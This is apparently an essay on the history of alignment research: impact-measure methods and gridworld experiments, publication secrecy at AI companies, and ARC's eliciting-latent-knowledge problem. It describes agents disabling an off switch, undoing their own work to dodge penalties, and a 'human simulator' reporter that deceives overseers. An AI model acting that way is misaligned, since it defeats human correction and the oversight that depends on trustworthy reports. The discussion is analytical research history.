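- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. It comes from Turner and his coauthors.

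The stepwise baseline needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later and may not fall off the end until two steps after that. The software therefore simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compares the two futures.

### A world with two vases

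The deviation could simply be how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps an agent needs to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where the maximum is over everything the agent could do and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, R is 1 when the agent can get to y and 0 when it can't. If γ is 0.99 and the agent needs ten steps to mend a vase, R is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the agent pays a little even for damage it could repair.

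The three deviations are:

- Unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′).
- Relative reachability: d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), where |S| is the number of possible states and the sum covers all of them. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state.
- Attainable utility: d = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|, where G is a set of other goals and V_g(s) is the most the agent could score on goal g starting from s.

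Consider a world that contains only two vases, which nobody can mend. It has four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both intact, from which the agent can reach all four. For attainable utility, let the other goals be to put flowers in the left vase and to put flowers in the right vase, worth 1 point each. With γ at 1, the deviations are:

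| What the agent breaks | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The left vase | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Both vases | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/2 = 1 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when an agent breaks one vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the other. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both increase if the agent breaks the second vase.

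Turner based his method, which he named attainable utility preservation, on the idea that an action has a big impact if it changes what someone can achieve. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) explains that the goals used to measure impact don't have to be anything people want, as long as they are varied enough. Unlike relative reachability, Turner's measure penalizes the agent for becoming better at those goals as well as for becoming worse. Turner later commented under Barnett's post that he wanted an agent that would do its job without gaining or losing power.

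### Stolen sushi and a rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal elsewhere, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, which Krakovna calls interference. The dish was uneaten at the start, so the agent would have been penalized when the person ate it. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

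The vase world also has a conveyor belt, but it carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation and the agent kept receiving a penalty for it. Undoing its own work in this way is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves the vase intact.

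In the third environment, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the starting position either way, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both routes and the agent takes the shorter one.

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
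|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Failed on the box | Failed on the sushi | Failed on the sushi |
| Inaction | Failed on the box, and on the vase when γ was below 1 | Passed all three only with γ at 1 and a penalty for losses alone | Failed on the vase when it penalized gains, and gave mixed results when it didn't |
| Stepwise inaction | Failed on the box | Passed all three | Passed all three |

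(Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The agent can never restore the exact starting state in that world, so its penalty is the same whatever it does.)

These results depend on tuning β with a score that real designers wouldn't have. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which counted side effects as well as task success. Someone who already had such a score for the real world could train the agent on it and wouldn't need an impact measure. The experiments show which combinations can work with a well-chosen β, but not how to choose it.

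Another gridworld had an off switch that would stop the agent before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gaining abilities left it alone. An agent that avoids being switched off can do more than it could in the baseline, so only a penalty on gains discourages it from disabling the switch. But that penalty also discourages an agent from making the world better.

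### Keeping other tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. If a robot breaks a vase, nobody can ask it to put flowers in that vase later. So they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

In their method, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. A future task that would take the agent n steps has a score of γⁿ. The agent gets the average score, multiplied by β, in full when it finishes its current task and a small fraction of it at each step before then.

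On its own, this reward makes the agent steal sushi again. One possible future task is to put the dish on a table. The task contributes 0.99² (about 0.98) if the agent takes the dish and could get it to the table in two steps, but the task contributes nothing if the person eats the sushi.

The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one gets the reward only when both have finished. If the imagined agent needs n′ steps, the contribution falls from γⁿ to

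γ^max(n, n′).

The imagined agent let the person eat the sushi, so it can never put the dish on the table. That task therefore adds nothing, whether or not the real agent steals the dish. A task involving the vase still counts because the imagined agent did not break the vase.

The paper also gives the first formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, it could get more reward than it would by following the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their remedy removes this incentive in any world without chance events.

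Chance events complicate impact measures because the right comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will come in and eat the sushi. The agent shouldn't take the dish if the person was going to come, but shouldn't destroy it if nobody was coming. Averaging over the two possibilities can't distinguish these cases. In a simulation, researchers can fix the random numbers so that the person either comes or stays away in both of the versions being compared. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that this wasn't very satisfying and that she didn't know how it would carry over to the real world.

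In worlds without chance events, the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. She found this reassuring because she had first written that measure down on intuition, and now had an argument that led to it.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also withdrew one of her earlier recommendations. She had favored the stepwise baseline because it prevented offsetting, but some offsetting is good. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline counts the broken vase as normal and gives the agent no reason to close the door. In a baseline that runs from the beginning, the door is still shut and the vase is safe, so the agent has a reason to close the door. They therefore went back to running the baseline from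 the beginning, although this brings back the problem of an agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. To address that, they proposed that whoever writes the task reward should reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue.

### What counts as doing nothing?

In a gridworld, the programmer includes a "stay put" action, so inaction is easy to define. A self-driving car on a highway has no equivalent, because doing nothing leads to a crash. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a winding road, where the stepwise baseline is always a crash, so an agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

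In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write that a baseline should be a safe course of action. Krakovna and colleagues had taken the opposite position, that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't to blame for what would have happened anyway. That reasoning works for sushi that a person would eat whether or not the agent existed, but not for a car that crashes because the agent decided to stop steering. Designing a safe baseline for the car, though, means working out how to drive safely, which is most of the original problem.

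On AXRP, Krakovna described another problem with running the baseline from the beginning. An agent that has worked for a year would have to compare the world with one in which it had done nothing for a year, and the two worlds would diverge further every day. She suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent finishes part of its task, but thought this was arbitrary. By then she considered every known baseline unsatisfying and thought there might be no elegant answer.

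Lindner and colleagues also criticized the 2020 solution to bad offsetting. If an agent earns points for as long as the vase stays intact, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then stop earning points. Many tasks also have no clear end after which the agent could start earning these points.

### From gridworlds to weather

The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states. A room with 30 objects that can each be intact or broken has 2³⁰ states (just over a billion) and more than a billion billion pairs. Even the future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle the puzzle, but the agent using it still averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

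Turner and two coauthors got further in 2020 with SafeLife, a set of large worlds in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. They found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Krakovna called these results encouraging in 2021 and thought SafeLife was the most complex test of an impact measure so far. She also said researchers still hadn't run the basic test in a realistic setting, where an agent crosses a simulated room without breaking the vases.

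More computing power might fix the problem of size, but not that of chaos. In a system like the weather, small changes lead to large ones later, so almost anything an agent does leads to a different future than doing nothing would. Lindner and colleagues point out that a large β would then stop the agent from acting at all. If the designers lowered β until the agent acted, the penalty might no longer deter it from causing a hurricane, because a hurricane and an ordinary change in the weather would both count as differences from the baseline.

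The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a better agent foresees more of these differences. This is a serious weakness in a method meant for systems much more capable than today's. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, an idea they credit to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

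Choosing β is also risky outside a simulation. Krakovna advised starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. But the range of safe and useful values may be narrow, and a single reduction could turn an idle agent into a dangerous one. Barnett describes a unit that Turner proposed for the penalty. The agent would calculate the impact of using a small machine to make one paperclip, and the designers would set their limit as a multiple of that. This makes the number easier to interpret, but the designers would still have to decide how many paperclips' worth of impact to allow.

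### A penalty that ignores what people value

Impact measures appealed to researchers because they didn't seem to require anyone to write down human values. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described the approach as a minimal form of alignment. An agent with a good impact measure might not do what people wanted, but it wouldn't do something catastrophic like turning the earth into paperclips.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind safety team's 2026 summary, was an early critic of impact measures. Barnett quotes his view that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do something useful. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a chemical plant run by an AI system that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Given a choice between a reaction that gives off a lot of oxygen and one that gives off a little poison,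 the system chooses the second because it produces less waste. Changing β, the weight on the penalty, doesn't fix this, because any value large enough to prevent the release of poison also shuts down the plant.

By May 2021 Krakovna mostly agreed with Shah. She said it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure without accounting for human values. She thought people could supply their values through weights on the states that matter most to them, or through the features an agent uses to describe the world. A household robot, for example, might learn to represent vases rather than the positions of their molecules. But she also raised the objection that if designers have to teach the agent what people care about, they may be able to teach it the whole task that way. She replied, though she said she was unsure, that a separate penalty might make the agent's reward easier for people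 to understand.

Turner noticed a related gap between an agent's abilities and people's. In a comment on Barnett's post, he pointed out that a thief who steals a television could easily return it, but the owner may have no way to make him. An agent may likewise keep every option open for itself while people lose theirs. Turner therefore came to think that impact measures should stop agents from gaining power, not just keep the world reversible.

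### Could agents just learn it from people?

Krakovna listed open questions about her own program in her 2019 slides, *Measuring side effects*. One was whether measuring side effects was useful at all, or whether agents could learn to avoid them from the people supervising their training. RLHF, the most prominent method for learning from human supervision, was then two years old.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they didn't know how well an agent could learn a general rule about side effects from human supervision, because that would depend on how many different situations people judged. They expected a built-in penalty for measured side effects to be more reliable, and repeated this in 2020. They also suggested combining the penalty with human supervision so that people could give less feedback.

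Neither paper tested the expectation against an agent trained on human judgments. Language models later made such training more attractive, because a model trained on text learns that people don't want others to break their vases or delete their files. The model may not act on what it has learned, but there is much less reason to define damage without reference to human opinion. Christiano thinks RLHF made some older alignment work unnecessary, but Krakovna hasn't said whether it was why she stopped.

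### Where the researchers went

Krakovna's list of publications, up to November 2025, has no paper on side effects after 2020. A month after the future-tasks paper, she and several colleagues published two papers about agents that tamper with their own feedback. In 2022 she worked with Shah and others on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its designers rewarded the right one. She wrote about power-seeking in 2023 and 2024, and joined projects that tested language models for dangerous abilities. According to her MATS profile, her recent work includes honeypots, situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave undetected.

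Richard Ngo, who worked with Krakovna on the future-tasks paper, was at OpenAI by 2022 and writing about how advanced systems might come to seek power. Ramana Kumar and Shane Legg, who also coauthored side-effects papers with her, continued to work with her on other subjects. Another coauthor, such as Laurent Orseau or Miljan Martic, could have continued the side-effects research without her, but the safety team's 2026 summary doesn't mention any such work.

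Krakovna gave her reason in an online exchange with Turner. In 2022 he published a retrospective on his doctorate that criticized much of his own work. She replied that she agreed impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she had moved on from them too. (Deconfusion means clarifying concepts that people use loosely.) She didn't say which problem had convinced her, or whether anyone at DeepMind had influenced the decision.

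The comment is brief but probably sincere, since Krakovna disagreed with Turner about power-seeking in the same exchange. He thought research on power-seeking was better than nothing but found it hard to imagine it solving alignment. She answered that this was plausible, and that his paper on the subject had helped her explain the risk to other researchers at DeepMind. Her praise for deconfusion also matches what she said on AXRP a year earlier, that the work would help clarify ideas like interference even if nobody ever used an impact measure.

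Turner had doubts about impact measures while he was still developing his own, and those doubts would apply even to a mathematically perfect measure. If people learned to build powerful AI before they learned to align it, he reasoned, everyone would have to keep using the impact penalty, and the first person to set it too low or remove it could cause a disaster. If the danger instead came from many systems gradually pushing the world in a bad direction, limiting the impact of any one of them might not help.

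Others had been pessimistic from early on. Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research. He approved of how Turner worked, and people whose judgment he trusted were excited about the topic, but he said the research was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. Turner quoted the remark in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, where he asked for the strongest arguments against his own project.

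### Scientific limits or new priorities?

The scientific-limits view fits this program better than it fits the others. As we would expect on that view, Krakovna and colleagues published the open-door counterexample to their own baseline in 2020. Lindner and his coauthors, who worked outside DeepMind, described the remaining difficulties a year later, and Turner, at a university, came to have similar doubts.

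Product pressure is a poor explanation for why the work stopped, because the experiments needed very little computing power and the work ended before ChatGPT was released. Later pressure at Google could explain why nobody there restarted it, but a lack of expertise could not. Turner and Lindner both joined DeepMind after their doctorates, and both are coauthors with Krakovna of a 2025 paper on the company's approach to AGI safety. DeepMind therefore had the inventors of the two main measures and one of their most thorough critics working on AGI safety. None of the three is known to have returned to impact measures there.

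New priorities probably played a part too. No one had proved that a good baseline was impossible, and in May 2021 Krakovna still called the choice of baseline one of the most interesting open questions. Someone who thought impact measures were essential might have spent years on it. Her move to goal misgeneralization suggests one reason she didn't. An impact measure improves the reward that designers write, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. If that failure is more likely, improving the penalty matters less. This is an inference from the subjects she chose, but if it is right, she changed priorities for scientific reasons and not in response to her employer.

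### Side effects after language models

Side effects have become a more practical problem. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that removes a computer virus and deletes files it should have left alone. Language-model agents now work on people's computers with permission to delete files, send messages and change code, so they can make this mistake in practice.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 paper on overseeing AI agents, is the clearest attempt to use the older ideas. The paper apparently came from outside the large AI companies.

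Some parts of the method should be easier to apply to these agents than to robots. When an agent asks to run a command on a computer, doing nothing has a fairly clear meaning, because the software can block the command. Measuring how far an action deviates from doing nothing is still hard. Relative reachability would need a list of everything the computer could be made to do afterwards, and attainable utility would need reliable estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals. A language model could estimate the damage, but its estimate would depend on what people have written about which files matter, rather than on a formula that ignores human values.

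## Publication review and secrecy

Publication review probably had little effect on the four programs. DeepMind's strict rules became public in 2025, after Christiano had left OpenAI, Irving had left DeepMind and Krakovna had given up impact measures. The rules also seem more likely to hold back results that make a product look bad than theorems about debate. Outsiders can't properly check how much review mattered, because they see only the papers that companies approve.

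### Why secrecy might hurt theory

The argument that secrecy harms alignment theory has three premises:

1. Theory advances through outside criticism. An engineer learns that a method has failed when the model misbehaves, but a flawed proof or definition can look fine until someone else checks it.
2. Companies' internal reviews delay or block the papers that outsiders would criticize.
3. Theorists care about publishing, so they leave companies that restrict it.

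If all three are true, a company can damage a theory program without cutting its budget.

The history of debate supports the first premise. Outsiders could find and fix the error in the prover-estimator theorem because a preprint was public. The corrected version appeared about a year after the first, so a six-month embargo could have extended the wait from about 12 months to 18. Work on impact measures also benefited from outsiders, since Lindner and his coauthors published their list of problems before any of them is known to have worked at DeepMind.

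Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI found the worst flaw in debate, obfuscated arguments, by trying to break their own method. A company that pays people to look for failures can therefore supply some of the criticism itself, though a small team will miss errors that a larger field would catch.

### DeepMind's rules of 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that new rules at DeepMind required several approvals before publication and imposed a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025).

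The rules had a commercial purpose. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI built its GPT models on, and Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* presents the rules as an attempt to stop helping rivals in this way. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that papers of interest to competitors went through a stricter review. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

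DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. This and the scientists' account could both be true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the papers that would help or encourage its competitors.

If the scientists' accounts are right, the rules threaten experimental alignment research more than theory. An experiment in which Gemini judges debates might reveal secrets about Gemini and make it look bad, while a theorem about idealized agents does neither.

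Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest another reason for a company to be nervous about such experiments. When researchers build small deceptive models to study how deception works, the results could encourage regulators to act. They could also show that the company knew how its products might be unsafe, which might make a court more likely to find it negligent after an accident.

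The publication record fits this distinction only loosely. DeepMind researchers published the 2025 theorem on world models and the prover-estimator paper within a few months of the Financial Times report. The rules didn't block either paper, but an embargo could have delayed both without any public sign. Most of the company's recent experiments on debate are unpublished, possibly because reviewers blocked their release, the work is unfinished or the results were dull.

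Testimony from safety researchers would be more conclusive than dates. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous, and accounts of its report don't identify any of them as alignment researchers. Apparently nobody on DeepMind's safety team has publicly compared how reviewers treat conceptual papers and papers that expose a fault in Gemini.

The rules may also have applied to university coauthors. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies typically require academic partners to get approval before publishing. The doctoral students in the causal incentives group could publish freely on their own, but a paper with a DeepMind coauthor was presumably subject to DeepMind's review.

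### Did researchers leave over it?

The data most often connected with the rules come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

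This is only a loose correlation. The first figure for hires per departure dates from almost two years before the Financial Times report, and two figures aren't enough to tell whether the decline sped up when the rules changed. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) also cites a dispute with staff over defense contracts.

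The places where departing staff went also count against the third premise. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined other companies with secrets to protect. OpenAI is hardly more open than DeepMind, yet it hired 5.7 people for each departure in 2025. A former DeepMind engineer complained instead that people who thought they had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. That complaint is evidence for the product-pressure view, and would be even if DeepMind had not changed its publication rules.

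Zeki's figures cover 20,900 people at ten companies, and the published results don't separate out alignment researchers, let alone theorists. The best evidence about the four programs is still what their leaders said and did. Christiano, Irving and Leike are not known to have blamed publication review for their departures. Everitt and Krakovna were still at DeepMind months after the new rules became public.

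### OpenAI's policy since 2018

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, said that the company published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety research would become more important. This implied that OpenAI planned to withhold research on how to build powerful AI while still publishing research on how to control it.

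OpenAI first tested the policy in 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later said that the decision came from an outdated view that AGI would arrive suddenly and that researchers therefore had to practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to its present strategy of releasing systems step by step.

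Competition became an explicit reason for secrecy in March 2023, when OpenAI cited it, along with safety, for leaving GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of the model's technical report. By 2024 the company was restricting what it called "high-value algorithmic secrets" to employees who needed to know them.

In *Our approach to alignment research*, published in 2022, OpenAI committed to sharing its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". The company seems to have let at least some of its theorists speak freely. Aaronson, for example, explained his unreleased watermark in a public lecture while he was still working there.

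An alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in January 2025 wrote in *Announcing* (2025) that the company was doing more safety research than the researcher had expected, but that the work "didn't really have a place to go". The obstacles the researcher described were more ordinary than censorship. Much of the work was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers didn't post on LessWrong.

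OpenAI started a separate alignment blog in December 2025. The introductory post, *Hello World*, says the blog is for work that the company wouldn't otherwise have published, including unfinished ideas. It also calls open discussion critical to testing those ideas, which is close to the first premise of the argument against secrecy. The post suggests that some conceptual work stayed private because publishing it was too much trouble, but since it was announcing a company blog, it may leave out less flattering reasons for not publishing.

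Altman's 2026 principles do not cover whether OpenAI will publish its research. He promises that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

### Exit agreements

Companies can also control what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from the ban on criticism, except those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticizing them.

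Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

These agreements covered criticism of the company, so they wouldn't have stopped a former employee from publishing a new proof. But they gave people with complaints a large financial reason to keep quiet, so the lack of complaints about publication review at OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that nobody had any. The lack of complaints since then is stronger evidence, though former employees still have to keep the company's information confidential.

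### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic decides what to publish mainly by subject. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic does publish a lot of safety research, including informal notes on a blog like the one OpenAI later started.

The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have put RLHF on either side of the line.

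### What counts of published papers can show

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, then used titles and abstracts to sort each paper into one category. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were about improving human feedback, a category that includes debate and amplification as well as RLHF. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about making models more robust and 9 about testing them for dangerous abilities.

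Only two papers were about "safety by design", the category for formal proofs of safety and attempts to define concepts such as agency precisely. Delaney and colleagues mention two papers from the causal incentives program as examples. They think companies have little incentive to do this work because it attracts little public attention, no regulator is likely to require it, and it doesn't improve current products. This would explain the low count even if companies weren't censoring papers.

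The count also misses many papers. A paper qualified only if it was on a company's website or its first author gave the company as an affiliation. That rule disadvantages the causal incentives group, whose university members were first authors of many of its papers. Errors in the search code also led IAPS, the think tank behind the study, to announce 61 papers before correcting the number to 80. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, wrote in a comment under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, that even the corrected count missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers.

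Strauss and colleagues used a larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, including 383 from the companies. They found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and also that it has shifted from pure research to building Gemini. Such a shift would reduce publication even if reviewers approved every paper.

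This study is no better suited to finding theoretical work. For most of the sample, Strauss and colleagues selected papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", which theoretical work on agents need not contain. Their data also lack the full InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Its percentages imply about six papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency and rational choice, in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because safety papers grew from 0.5% of 6,946 conference papers to 6.4% of 20,160. The figures cover authors from everywhere, so they can't show what any company did.

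The number of papers a company publishes depends on both how many its researchers write and what share reviewers approve, so even a complete count of published papers wouldn't show how many were withheld. If a company published two papers, its researchers may have written only those two, or they may have written 20 and had a tenth approved. Researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper, in which case even the company's own records wouldn't show it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but says that it mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about. Early conceptual work often deals with problems that haven't reached that stage.

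### A nonprofit that chose secrecy

Organizations outside industry also keep alignment theory private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit cofounded by Yudkowsky, had no products to protect when it announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, gave several reasons in MIRI's *2018 Update*.

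Soares's main concern was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build dangerous AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that users know how large an error could be, but it doesn't make ordinary computation any faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though nobody could have classified photographs with it alone. Soares thought MIRI should publish alignment theory widely if it was like interval arithmetic, but that publication might do harm if it was more like probability theory. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which it would be.

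Habryka's complaint about RLHF is a version of the same worry, so the concern isn't limited to abstract mathematics.

Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers said they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they were safe to share. They also said they thought more freely on retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares doubted outsiders were losing much, since people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the research was for. This weakens the first premise of the argument against secrecy, because criticism from people who misunderstand the question is of little use.

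He conceded that the drawbacks would be substantial. MIRI would get less feedback from outside scientists, find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved support. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the decision was useful if only because others would learn from its consequences.

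The policy's effects have been hard to interpret. MIRI later moved away from agent foundations because, according to a statement quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would produce significant results in time. Readers' comments under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discuss MIRI's turn toward policy and public outreach, which Soares had said in 2018 was not what MIRI did best. Secrecy may have slowed the research, but MIRI also grew pessimistic about agent foundations, on which it had published for years before the secrecy policy.

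## Where the theorists went: the Alignment Research Center and other groups

Christiano left OpenAI to work on theory, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that still does this work. For about four years ARC had no clear way to measure its progress. It has since found a method that predicts the behavior of simple, untrained neural networks better than the usual method does, but it can't yet do the same for the trained models that companies sell. Of the other researchers who left the companies' programs, some worked on theory, some ran experiments, and some joined rival companies.

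### Why Christiano left

In his online Q&A in spring 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI mainly to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. He had long expected to return to them, and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place to do so, for "a variety of reasons" that he didn't list. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

Other departures affected the timing. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from talking to people elsewhere. The departures had also led OpenAI to reorganize some of its safety work, and he felt this was a good moment for his team to change managers, though he admitted he might have been rationalizing.

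He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply alignment methods to the latest models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment through poor work under pressure, even if the problem wasn't very hard. He expected teams with practice to do better, and thought the same teams would have to test and adopt any big new ideas the problem turned out to need.

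This mostly supports the division-of-labor view. Nothing in Christiano's account suggests that OpenAI stopped him from doing theory, but managing a team that ran large experiments probably left him little time for it. He may also have left partly over complaints he didn't mention, though he was still defending his time at OpenAI two years later.

On his old team at OpenAI, Christiano had argued for building a method and studying how it broke. ARC instead rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible story about how it eventually fails, so they can rule out most ideas on paper. ARC concedes that this may make them miss methods that would work on real models. The approach is also cheap, and by July 2022 ARC had received just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

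Christiano was unusually hopeful about this approach. In 2021 he thought there was about an even chance that someone could develop an algorithm that looked on paper as if it should align powerful systems. Most people around him thought this was unlikely but were glad he was trying.

### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), ARC's first major report, is about how to get a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check its answers. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show.

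Suppose a plan would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond. The predictor may contain the information that the diamond will be gone, since it had to account for the thief to get the video right, but it outputs only the video.

The designers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters could do well:

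- The honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

As long as people understand what is happening, the two reporters give the same answers. When the thief uses the photograph, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The designers can't tell from the training examples which reporter they have, because the photograph would also fool the people who write the answers used in training.

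A few such cases in the training data would make things worse. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and are fooled into getting 100 of them wrong. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the honest reporter matches only 9,900, so training that rewards agreement with the labels would favor the simulator.

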